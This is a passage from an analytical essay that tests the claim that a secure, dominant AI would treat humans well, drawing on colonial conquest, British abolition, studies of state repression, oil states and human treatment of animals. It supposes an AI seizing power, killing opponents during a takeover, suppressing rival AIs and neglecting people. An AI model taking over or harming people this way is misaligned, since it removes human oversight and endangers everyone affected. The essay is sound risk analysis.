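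Anderson and McChesney blame the standing army for much of the fighting between settlers and Native Americans. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers at the taxpayer's expense, and officers could advance their careers by fighting. Anderson tested this explanation with a regression in a later book. According to Birzer's (2017) review of the book, the number of battles a year rose by almost 11 after the Mexican War and by about 25 after the Civil War.

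Part of the jump in battles may reflect better record-keeping, because the counts come from army records and an army probably records its battles more carefully than a militia does. Also, not every treaty was a fair trade. In 1835 a small faction of the Cherokee signed away the nation's land in the southeast, and soldiers then drove the rest of the nation west. Thousands died. Rockwell (2025), in *War & the Administrative State, 1776–1900*, finds extensive warfare against Indigenous peoples throughout the century, starting well before the army grew.

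Even so, the general trend is the opposite of what the claim predicts. As the power gap widened, settlers had less to fear from Native Americans and used more force against them. They had wanted land all along, and the danger of fighting for it had been one of their main reasons to buy it instead. Fox worried that an AI nobody could punish would behave the same way.

The fighting was essentially over by the end of 1890, when soldiers killed a large number of Lakota at Wounded Knee, but Native Americans kept losing land in peacetime. The Dawes Act of 1887 split reservations into family plots, typically of 160 acres, and opened the remaining land to settlers. Many families later sold their plots or forfeited them for unpaid taxes. Native American holdings shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to roughly 50 million in 1934. The New Zealand court had also awarded the Moriori their few reserves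 as individual property, and the government now acknowledges that this made the land easier to lose.

Gain was again the main motive, but allotment also had sincere supporters, who called themselves friends of the Indian and thought owning private property would turn tribespeople into prosperous citizens. Reformers with similar ideas ran boarding schools that separated children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best-known school in 1879, wanted to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". A federal investigation completed in 2024 confirmed that at least 973 children died in the schools.

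Pratt did not fear Native Americans, and he cared about what they might become, but he cared very little about what they wanted. His attitude is a human precedent for Soares's worry that an AI might care only about *something like* humans, although Pratt at least wanted the children to live.

Congress partly reversed course in 1934, 44 years after Wounded Knee, when it ended allotment under pressure from white critics who had documented the poverty allotment had caused. According to Birzer, Anderson counts the 1934 law among the harmful ones too, because he thinks federal officials were still imposing their own ideas on the tribes. In the 1950s Congress tried to dissolve many tribes as legal bodies. A more lasting change came in the 1970s, after Native American activists occupied Alcatraz and lawyers took old treaties to court. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that tribes in Washington State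 were entitled to up to half the salmon catch under treaties from the 1850s. In 1975 Congress let tribes run many of their own schools and services.

The fishing case shows that a weak group can benefit from a bargain it struck when it was stronger. But the tribes needed a court that could bind the government, and Olson pointed out that an absolute ruler has no court above it.

### Britain and the slave trade

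Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best historical evidence that a dominant power can give up a large gain to help people who cannot threaten it. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the empire's slaves in the 1830s. The navy spent decades stopping other countries' slave ships.

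*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British people died in the effort, most of them from disease. Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national product in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

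Only 0.05 of the 1.78 per cent paid for ships and diplomats. The largest items were business lost in the slave trade itself, at 0.55 per cent, and reduced exports to the West Indies, at 0.54. (The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent, but the difference hardly matters.) Britain was mostly giving up what it had gained by doing harm. As a share of its resources, it gave up about a billion times what a patient AI would lose by delaying its expansion for a month. An AI that cared about humans as much as Britain's voters came to care about slavery would spare them easily, so it matters a great deal why those voters came to care.

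Disapproval of slavery did not produce British abolitionism. Most Britons had thought slavery wrong since the middle of the eighteenth century, and in 1772 a court ruled that any slave who reached British soil was free. Yet until the 1780s no sizeable group wanted to do anything about slavery overseas. On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an agent can care slightly about others without using even a small share of its resources to help them.

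Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change to the Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. English law barred Dissenters from universities and many offices. They saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt system that oppressed them at home and Africans abroad. They also believed that God punished nations. In 1783, the year Britain lost its American colonies, Quakers began the mass campaign with a pamphlet in which they wrote, "Can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?"

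So fear contributed even here, because the abolitionists thought that God would punish Britain even though the slaves could not. Christiano's suggestion that a victorious AI might behave well because it could be in a simulation relies on a similar fear. Like the Dissenters, the AI would be dominant as far as it could tell, but would worry about an unseen judge.

The abolitionists also needed political leverage, because they were few. In 1807 the three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5 per cent of adults, and only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to the cause. But Britain's ruling conservatives needed to look responsive to public opinion, and abolition threatened them less than letting more people vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. The gap between the two main parties was never more than 16 points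 in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so either party risked defeat if it lost the Dissenters' support. Kaufmann and Pape call such bargains between moralists and ordinary politicians "saintly logrolls".

The timing of Britain's abolition of the slave trade gives some support to the theory that people's moral concern widens when they feel safe. The House of Commons passed abolition bills in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords shelved them. The French Revolution then frightened conservatives into opposing reform of every kind, and between 1795 and 1805 the Commons narrowly rejected six more bills. By 1806 the threat of revolution had receded and the navy had destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

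Besides safety from France, Kaufmann and Pape credit a change of government and the conservatives' need to restore their legitimacy after years of wartime repression. They think abolition failed around 1790 partly because the elite's hold on power was only moderately vulnerable. Emancipation in 1833 followed riots and a widespread fear of revolution. Britain's rulers therefore did the most for the slaves while safe from foreign enemies but somewhat afraid of their own people. A fully secure elite would have had less reason to give way.

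In 1831 slaves in Jamaica revolted. Militias led by the planters killed hundreds of them and burned chapels, which disgusted the British public. In 1833 abolitionists delivered petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Parliament then paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation and made the slaves keep working as "apprentices" until another campaign won their freedom in 1838. That was 51 years after abolitionists formed their first national committee, and about two centuries after English planters began using slaves in the Caribbean.

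Britain did not always put moral motives ahead of financial ones, either. Until 1846 Britons paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because Parliament taxed slave-grown imports more heavily. When Parliament equalised the duties that year, demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa exceeded 78,000 a year. Britain still kept up its patrols, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. Brazil soon gave in. Naval dominance made this possible, but it had also served the slave trade for a century before Dissenters gave Britain a different aim.

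### Rome without a rival

The Roman historian Sallust, writing in the first century BC, believed that security made the powerful worse. In *The War with Jugurtha*, he argues that fear of the enemy kept Rome's morals sound until Rome destroyed its rival Carthage in 146 BC. After that, he says, the nobles abused their position, a few men divided the spoils of war, and soldiers' parents and small children lost their homes if they had a powerful neighbour. In *The War Against Catiline*, he says that a government "second to none in equity and excellence became cruel and intolerable".

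Sallust was a moralist looking back on a century he had not lived through, and he had been accused of plundering a province himself. Romans were also cruel while they still had a rival. In 167 BC, according to ancient accounts, a Roman army enslaved 150,000 people in Epirus, northwestern Greece. Carthage had surrendered its weapons before the final siege, and the Romans razed it anyway. Sallust partly admits this when he says that the early Romans reserved their quarrels for their enemies. Fear of Carthage may have made Romans treat each other better, but it did little to improve how they treated foreigners.

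Sallust's examples suggest a believable mechanism, though he does not spell it out. A state with a dangerous enemy needs its poorer citizens to fight, so it has a reason to leave them their farms. Once the enemy is gone, it needs them less. An AI that relied on human help against a rival might likewise treat its helpers well only until the rival was beaten. This counts against the claim that a secure AI would become benign only where the AI had feared the rival rather than the humans. Where the rival was forcing the AI to neglect people, as in Christiano's race between AIs, victory could still leave people better off.

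### From conquerors to an AI

These cases don't show how often secure conquerors behave well, because they were not chosen to be representative. Notorious atrocities attract historians, and Kaufmann and Pape picked Britain because it had sacrificed more than any other country. They know of only one case that clearly qualifies as a country sacrificing so much for a moral goal abroad. Restraint is also easy to miss. India, for example, could easily take North Sentinel Island, but it forbids anyone to approach, and it did not retaliate when the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018. Statistical studies of mass killing are better suited to estimating frequencies because they compare violent periods with quiet ones. But one good counterexample refutes the premise that the strong harm the weak only when threatened, and the treatment of the Moriori is such a counterexample.

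The surviving records are uneven. A leading historian of Wybalenna wrote in 1987 that the exiles "recorded nothing themselves". But Stevens based a book on the newspaper, sermons, letters and petitions they wrote there, and finds a lively community whose members considered themselves a free people. We know how many Moriori died largely because their elders kept count. Peoples who left no such records, or no survivors, are probably missing from the history, which would make conquest look milder than it was.

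A more basic difficulty is that all the conquerors were human. They could learn their victims' languages and recognise them as people. The Dissenters condemned slavery because they believed that Africans had reason and souls like their own, and an AI might see no such likeness between itself and humans. But an AI might also lack the conquerors' racial contempt and wish for glory, as Pinker would expect, and it might have no officers who need a war to win promotion. Those differences would reduce cruelty, but they would do much less to prevent harms like the loss of 88 million acres or the damp houses at Oyster Cove, which people could have caused without hatred, because they wanted the land or did not care about those living there.

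Most of the improvements also depended on someone with power over the people doing the harm. The Moriori appealed to the British government, which had power over their captors. The exiles at Wybalenna wrote to the Queen because the colony's officials answered to her. Tribes in Washington State could turn to a federal judge, and slaves in the British colonies had the support of voters who could bring down a government. By definition, people under a dominant AI would have nobody with power over it to petition.

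Weaker humans' best hope would be dissent inside the AI. A single system running as a million copies with the same goals would have no equivalent of the Quakers who opposed slavery. Copies that learned different things might come to disagree, and a group of separately trained AIs could well include some that cared about people. But thirty members of Parliament could change British policy only because larger factions needed public approval and, later, Dissenters' votes. A few sympathetic AIs would need similar leverage, such as control of machines the others needed, and an AI regime secure against its own members would have denied them that leverage.

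## Statistical studies of secure and threatened rulers

Political scientists have compared mass killing, repression and war across many countries and years. They have found that governments kill far more often when somebody is trying to overthrow them. This seems to support the claim that secure rulers are safe, but it is hard to tell what the unchallenged governments would have done if someone had opposed them.

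### Threats and mass killing

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, asked why some civil wars and collapsing regimes lead to mass murder when most do not. Harff took 126 such episodes that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the government or a rival authority committed genocide or "politicide", the attempt to destroy a group because of its politics. Harff looked for conditions that set these 35 apart a year before the killing began, and found six that raised the odds:

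| Condition | Odds of mass murder multiply by |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 |
| An earlier genocide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Little foreign trade, compared with a lot | 2.58 |
| Rulers drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Rulers with an ideology that excludes some group | 2.55 |
| Much upheaval in the previous 15 years, compared with little | 1.70 |

A failing state with none of these six factors had about a 3 per cent chance of mass murder, and one with all six had a 90 per cent chance. Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 episodes of mass murder but gave false alarms for 25 of the other 91 episodes, so about half of its alarms were wrong. Hazlett reassessed the model with more than ten years of new data in *New Lessons Learned?* (2011) and found that its forecasts were not usable without adjustments.

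Upheaval has the smallest effect in the table, but every country in the sample was already in upheaval, so the model cannot be used to compare secure rulers with insecure ones. A simpler count is more useful, and it shows that settled governments hardly ever started genocides or politicides. Of the 37 that began between 1955 and 1998, all but one happened during or just after a war, revolution or change of regime. The exception was in Syria, where the government was putting down a rebellion too small to be listed among these upheavals.

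Harff gives two explanations. Upheaval makes rulers feel threatened, and it also gives them an opportunity to get rid of people they already wanted to remove. Sri Lanka fits the first explanation. By mid-1989 Marxist rebels were close to military victory, and a desperate government gave the army a free hand. The army killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. By January 1990 it had destroyed the rebel leadership and terrorised its supporters, and the killing stopped. In Cambodia, by contrast, the Khmer Rouge targeted the Cham, a Muslim minority that posed no obvious threat. In Indonesia in 1965–66, massacres across the country killed at least half a million people after a coup attempt had already failed.

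Harff's list also omits a great deal of harm, because it covers only deliberate killing. It leaves out the Chinese famine that began in 1959, ten years after the Communists had won the civil war. That famine killed tens of millions of people, while Harff estimates that all genocides and politicides since 1945 killed between 12 and 22 million. Any study that counts only intentional attempts to destroy a group will miss most of the harm that rulers do through indifference.

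A ruler who fears an enemy may kill people who pose no threat themselves. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. It was more likely still when the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a major military threat. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often rely on local civilians for supplies, so governments attack the civilians instead. An AI that feared a rival might likewise attack people who could be useful to that rival. Security would help here, because an AI with no rivals would not have this reason to attack people.

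Lesser forms of repression follow a similar pattern. In *State Repression and Political Order*, Davenport (2007) reviewed forty years of research on arrests, bans, torture and killing by governments. Every statistical study of how governments respond to challenges had found that they increase repression, whatever the period, the countries or the method of measurement. Davenport calls this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness".

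The statistical evidence that frightened rulers are dangerous is strong, but it doesn't show that rulers who aren't frightened are safe.

### How a secure ruler can look gentler than it is

Suppose two rulers each have a policy of killing one protester in ten. The first looks weak, so 10,000 people protest and 1,000 die. The second has informers on every street, so nobody protests and nobody dies. A researcher who compared the deaths would conclude that security had made the second ruler kinder, although both have the same policy.

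Something like this may explain a result in Davenport's review that researchers call "more murder in the middle". Some studies find that governments mixing autocracy and democracy use the most repression, full autocracies use relatively little, and full democracies use the least. A dictator whose subjects have given up resisting has little need for violence. Databases built from newspapers make the problem worse, because newspapers tend to report large, violent or unusual events, and successful intimidation produces none.

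Earlier violence can create the same illusion. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) describes an analysis by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They argue that when a government commits mass killing during a civil war, its opponents are less able to fight again and the peace lasts longer. If the killing begins only after the war, it creates new grievances without weakening the opposition, and fighting returns sooner. Some of the calm, secure governments in the data are therefore calm because they killed so many people earlier. An AI that exterminated its opponents during a takeover and then treated the survivors well would be calm for the same reason.

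Causation can also run the other way, because a brutal government may provoke the rebellion that threatens it. A statistical link between threat and killing would then partly reflect which governments were brutal to begin with. Davenport found that repression reduced dissent in some studies, made it worse in others, and made no difference in the rest.

One way around these problems is to follow the same government over time and see whether repression ends when the danger does. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Death and Life of State Repression* summarises a book in which Davenport and Appel did this for spells of repression between 1976 and 2006. They found that repression is "sticky", meaning that it changes slowly, adapts poorly to circumstances, and rarely falls unless something disturbs the ruling group. They also found that democratization reduced repression, whereas foreign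 sanctions, military intervention and public shaming did not.

This is a problem for the claim. If repression were only a response to danger, it should fade once the challengers stop. Instead, a disturbance to the people in power usually ended it, and a secure AI would never face one. Such a disturbance can also be dangerous. Davenport, in *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, examined 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that democracy generally reduced repression, but the transition to it tended to increase repression, especially through political restrictions.

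Governments also sometimes use repression without waiting for a threat. Davenport's review describes the American Communist Party between the 1930s and the 1960s as quite tame in its behaviour, yet the government's campaign against it was severe. *Licensing Repression* (Davenport 2015) gives the same campaign as an example of officials identifying a threat before any dissent takes place. The United States was largely secure at home in those years. Its officials reacted to what communists believed and might one day do, and a powerful government can always find people who might act against it in the future.

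A superintelligence would have no police department trying to protect its budget, so it might drop ineffective repression faster than human governments do. It would still have every reason to keep effective repression, such as a permanent ban on building rival AIs. As in the example of the two protest policies, such a ban might cause no deaths because nobody would dare to break it. That would be an enormous benefit to people who would otherwise die, but it would not show that the AI was kind, and they could not count on it to protect them if the AI wanted something other than obedience.

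### Power without checks

The political scientist R. J. Rummel thought the main danger was power itself. In *R. J. Rummel on Genocide*, he places government institutions first in his list of the causes and conditions of genocide, ahead of motives. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments had murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle, and that democracies were responsible for about two million of them. He concluded that governments kill more freely the less anyone can restrain them.

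Rummel's totals are shaky because he compiled them from other people's estimates, which varied wildly and sometimes came from exiles with a cause to promote. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and found them much too high. The totals depend just as much on which deaths Rummel chose to count. He originally left out most deaths in China's great famine, but in 2005 he decided that Mao had knowingly caused them and added 38 million, which raised the total by more than a fifth.

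Rummel's ranking of governments is more reliable than his death totals. Harff, using a different definition and a much shorter list of cases, also found that autocracy multiplied the odds of mass murder by 3.5. Davenport's review covers studies that separated the parts of democracy, and in those studies limits on what the head of government can do reduced repression the most. Democratic leaders are generally less secure in their jobs than dictators, since voters can dismiss them, yet they kill fewer of their own citizens. In this comparison, a leader's insecurity protects the public, provided that the leader has to fear the public and cannot suppress it by force.

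These limits mainly protect the people who can use them. Harff points out that in nineteenth-century Australia and the United States, democratic institutions for the white majority coexisted with the destruction of indigenous peoples. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) used 193 cases of colonial war between 1816 and 2003 to measure how states behave towards people outside their own political system. Three-quarters of the states in colonial wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states, and mass killing was nearly twice as common. MacDonald quotes an estimate that wars of colonial expansion alone killed 25 to 30 million people, 95 per cent of them civilians.

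If fear were the main cause of such harm, wars between states should be worse, since a neighbouring army, unlike a distant village, can conquer the capital. MacDonald found that colonial powers were more likely to attack civilians when their opponents used guerrilla tactics, as Valentino and colleagues would expect. But perceived racial difference also made attacks more likely, as did reliance on settlers, who competed with the inhabitants for land and labour. Colonial officials certainly felt some fear, because they were few and often controlled little outside the towns, but the governments that sent them could nearly always have stayed out without endangering themselves.

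After the Cold War, the United States became the only great power. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* counts the wars that followed. From 1990 to 2011 the United States was at war in 13 of 22 years, or 59 per cent. Great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, when there were several of them, and 16 per cent between 1946 and 1989, when there were two. The political scientist William Wohlforth had expected having a single great power to be good for peace, since nobody could hope to win a war against it.

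Monteiro's percentages make the jump look larger than it was because they are averages over all the great powers of the time, so a peaceful one offsets a warlike one. The wars in Korea and Vietnam would account for about 13 of the 14 great-power years of war between 1946 and 1989, so the United States alone was at war for about 30 per cent of the Cold War. By that estimate, the share of time it spent at war roughly doubled after it lost its rival. The world as a whole did not become unusually warlike. By Monteiro's counts, a new war involving a great power began about every four years before 1945, every 15 years during the Cold War, and every five or six years afterwards.

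Monteiro's explanation is that during the Cold War, a small country in a dispute with one superpower could turn to the other for protection, but afterwards it had nobody to turn to. It also could not be sure what the United States intended, so it had a reason to arm itself, and the United States might then go to war to stop it. This can happen even when the dominant power only wants to keep things as they are. Likewise, people under a dominant AI would have a reason to seek a means of defence, and the AI would have a reason to stop them.

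This is only weak evidence about a truly secure power. Monteiro considers the period too short for a proper test. Russia and China could still deter an American attack, and the attacks of September 2001 showed that the United States was still vulnerable. Years at war are also a crude measure of harm, because the 1991 war drove an invader out of Kuwait. Still, the United States did not become less willing to fight just after its chief enemy disappeared.

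### Rulers who do not need their people

Olson's stationary bandit leaves people enough to live on because it wants to tax them again. Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, show what can happen when rulers have another source of income. Their governments get most of their money from oil, which takes few workers to extract, and many of those workers can be foreigners. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* cites the observation that resource-rich countries can become less democratic than otherwise similar countries, and warns that human rights could weaken in the same way if AI leaves most people with little economic value.

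Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the revenue. That makes sense, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the revenue, but it leaves a much shorter period to test.

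Norway is an exception. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, lists it as a rentier state alongside Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norwegians already had a working democracy when they found oil, and they used that democracy to keep control of the money. So people can remain well off after their government stops depending on their work, if they have enough power when the change comes. Humans would lack that power after an AI takeover.

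Rulers of oil states are also less independent than they look. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that oil revenue lets a state buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This implies that the state still needs their loyalty. The Gulf monarchies have allowed their citizens little say in government but have given them free healthcare and public jobs, surely in part because they fear unrest. A secure AI would not need workers or fear a coup, so the example of oil states probably understates how much an independent ruler could neglect people.

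Kulveit and colleagues build a much broader argument on this. They say that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human work. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, which is why most people have money and why businesses try to please them. States needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, so they had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a tyrant needs police who will obey, and so cannot do too much harm to the population they come from.

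AI could remove each of these reasons by doing the work, generating the tax revenue and running the police. Governments and companies would adopt it because their competitors were doing so, and no AI would have to plan a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but lose their influence, and a worse one in which AIs outbid them for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities in a booming economy. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would help at first, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

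History may be too reassuring about the harm an AI could do through indifference. Some past regimes were monstrous, but Kulveit and colleagues observe that all of them relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI that ran its own mines, factories and guards would not collapse if it let people starve.

Drago and Laine make a similar case from the point of view of those in charge. A government builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and a company offers family leave because good employees could go elsewhere. They argue that if AI could do the work, powerful actors would lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people. They call this the intelligence curse.

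One objection to the comparison with oil is that an oil well keeps its value with little work, while the owner of an AI has to keep improving it or lose to a competitor, and so can't just live off the proceeds. This may matter a good deal while many companies and countries are competing, though it is less clear that they would spend the extra effort on people. The objection would no longer apply once one AI had beaten all its rivals.

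Being needed also helps workers mostly when they can refuse to work, leave or threaten trouble. Slaves could not do these things, and a dominant AI could prevent people from doing them. The argument from need is therefore best read as describing one protection that people would lose, because even in the cases that best support it, the people who were needed also had some power to refuse.

Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. This is the strongest evidence that being needed is not the only reason people are treated well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, and that younger taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners also have children who love them, and many strangers would be ashamed to let them starve. Under a dominant AI, votes would have no force, and the AI would have no old age to plan for. Affection could still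 protect people, but only if the AI felt it for them or cared about the affection they have for one another.

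## How humans treat animals that cannot threaten them

The treatment of animals is the closest precedent for life under a dominant AI, and Russell's gorilla comparison relies on it. Humans are far more powerful than other animals and belong to a different species. Unlike conquered peoples, animals can't talk to the humans who dominate them, and most are even less of a danger. They also can't vote or petition a ruler.

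The analogy with animals is far from perfect. Unlike animals, humans can argue, keep a bargain and explain what they want. They will also have created any AI that comes to dominate them, and today's AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, some of it about mercy. An AI would also have no evolved taste for meat. These differences give some reason to hope that an AI would treat humans better than humans treat chickens. On the other hand, humans are mammals, and a calf's cry affects them in a way that a human cry might not affect an AI.

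### Animals people eat

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is about eleven animals per person, and most were chickens, which pose little threat to people. The total grew by 1.85 per cent in a year when the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. It excludes fish, which the FAO records by weight. It also excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

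People do this harm for gain, not out of fear. A defender of the claim could point out that some people, such as poor herders, need the food. But if need were the main reason, people should kill fewer animals as they get richer and can afford alternatives, and mostly they kill more. Our World in Data's *People in richer countries tend to eat more meat* reports a strong positive relationship between a country's income and its supply of meat per person.

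Economic growth might harm animals at first and improve their treatment later. Frank (2008) proposed this hypothesis in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, adapting the economist Simon Kuznets's idea that growth first widens inequality and then narrows it. Frank looked at farming, laboratories, pets and the fur trade, and found that some measures had reached a turning point while others showed no sign of one.

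Later tests are mixed too. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarises one that found little evidence of the curve, except perhaps for companion animals. Experiments on animals increased in high-income European countries, although those on cats and dogs began to level off in the richest. Equality predicted animal welfare better than income did. Among rich countries, the more equal ones had lower meat consumption and stricter rules protecting animals.

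For meat alone, *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) does find that consumption rises with income and then falls. Across 79 countries from 1991 to 2018, consumption of animal protein peaks at an income of about $43,000 to $45,000 per person. *How Much Meat Do We Eat?* puts the turning point near $40,000, but only six of the 35 countries it studied had reached it.

The curve is less encouraging for animals than it seems. At the peak, people eat about 52 grams of animal protein a day, which is roughly as much protein as they need from all sources. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the incomes in the larger study lie beyond the turning point, so the evidence that consumption levels off is stronger than the evidence that it falls. The study also measures protein rather than the number of animals killed. A beef carcass weighs as much as more than a hundred chickens, so if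 a family switches from beef to chicken, it can eat the same amount of meat but cause far more animals to be killed. People who do cut down may do so for their health or the environment, which the study lists as possible reasons alongside animal welfare.

Animal protection laws can improve while the numbers get worse. *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* points out that research on income has tried to explain how well animals live rather than which laws protect them. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters backed minimum space requirements for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. But in 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. Switzerland already had some of the strictest rules in the world, and its voters could have afforded more expensive meat.

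People sometimes kill animals even when sparing them would cost very little. Egg producers kill several billion male chicks a year, because males don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Testing the eggs for sex before they hatch would prevent this for a cent or two per egg sold. Germany and France have banned the killing, but most countries have not. Shoppers are rarely asked to pay the extra cent, though few would refuse.

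### Whales after the kerosene lamp

Whales posed no threat to people on shore. People hunted them for their oil, much of which was burned in lamps in the nineteenth century. The catch fell after coal gas and kerosene replaced whale oil for lighting, but whales were still not safe, so the need to light homes was not the only reason people harmed them.

Whaling became more destructive in the twentieth century. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. By mid-1962 they had killed as many sperm whales as earlier whalers had in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined, according to a passage quoted in Boston magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*. When one species became scarce, the whalers moved on to another.

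Messinger and Trembath explain in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that manufacturers had found new uses for whale oil, including margarine, lubricants and cosmetics. Oil-powered ships could also reach whales that sailing ships could not, and crews could process the catch on board. The sperm whale catch peaked at three times its previous high. The whalers' growing power made things worse for whales because it made more of them worth catching. An AI that stopped needing people for one purpose could likewise find another, which might be worse for them.

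Countries agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, and the moratorium took effect in 1986. Writers disagree about whether this was a sacrifice. The journalist Ed Conway credits the bans with saving the whales and thinks they forced industry to find substitutes. Messinger and Trembath, who write for an institute that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, say the substitutes came first. They quote lubricant engineers who reported in 1971 that replacements for sperm oil were already as good and as cheap. The United States passed its law protecting marine mammals the following year. But one engineer warned that few of the replacements matched all the qualities of sperm oil, so they weren't quite as ready as Messinger and Trembath suggest. Whalers had also depleted one species after another, so by the 1970s countries had much less whaling left to give up.

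Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit whaling. Whaling still paid well then, and the catch rose steeply afterwards. The Soviet Union alone killed about 534,000 whales during the twentieth century and failed to report a third of them to the commission.

The moratorium has lasted better than lack of profit alone would explain. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling*, a campaign group's report, counts more than 44,000 whales killed commercially since 1986, or a little over a thousand a year. The twentieth-century average was 29,000 a year. Some species have recovered enough that hunting them could be profitable again, yet most governments don't want to. In October 2026, a proposal that might have reopened commercial whaling failed, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). Only Iceland, Norway and Japan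 still hunt whales commercially, and Iceland's government plans a bill that could end it there, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). It seems that people found it easier to start caring about whales once they no longer needed them, and that they have kept caring since.

### Horses after the tractor

Some optimists expect an AI to treat people as many species treat each other. Species often help, avoid or ignore one another, and it is fairly rare for one to wipe out another. In the highlands of Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the monkeys' young. The wolves catch rodents more easily there, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. People could probably exterminate honeybees but look after them because they pollinate crops. Biologists call a relationship that benefits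 both species mutualism.

Mutualism protects the weaker side only while the stronger side has no better option. Unlike wolves, which cannot build a machine to catch rodents, people can build machines to replace the animals they work with. They replaced farm horses with tractors despite a very old partnership.

*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) puts the number of horses and mules in the United States at 26.5 million in 1915. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that feeding them took about 93 million acres of cropland, or three and a half acres each. Tractors needed no pasture, and in one study from the South they cut the cost of some farm work by up to half. By 1960 there were 3.1 million horses and mules left, 88 per cent fewer than in 1915.

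Farmers caused part of the decline by breeding fewer horses and mules, but they also sold many for slaughter. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that about 40 per cent of those that disappeared from farms from 1948 to 1958, or about 2.7 million animals, went to plants that made them into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. The farmers had nothing against the animals, which were in much the same position as the people in Thompson's model when the AI can replace them and put their land to more profitable use.

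The American horse population partly recovered as people took up riding for pleasure, and by 2003 it was about 9.2 million, a third of its old peak. Horses were no longer the best way to pull a plough, but rich people would still pay for their company. This is evidence that affection can replace usefulness as a reason to keep animals. But the recovery came too late to help the horses of 1950, and later horses live where their owners choose and breed when their owners allow it. An AI that enjoyed having people around might be content with a tenth as many of them.

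### Wolves

Of the animals in this record, wolves come closest to being an enemy. They very rarely attack people in North America, but they kill livestock and the deer and elk that hunters want. The National Park Service cites both reasons for the poisoning and shooting of predators in Yellowstone. Between 1914 and 1926, people killed at least 136 wolves inside the park, according to the agency's *History of Wolf Management*. By the middle of the century, almost no wolves were left in the United States outside Alaska.

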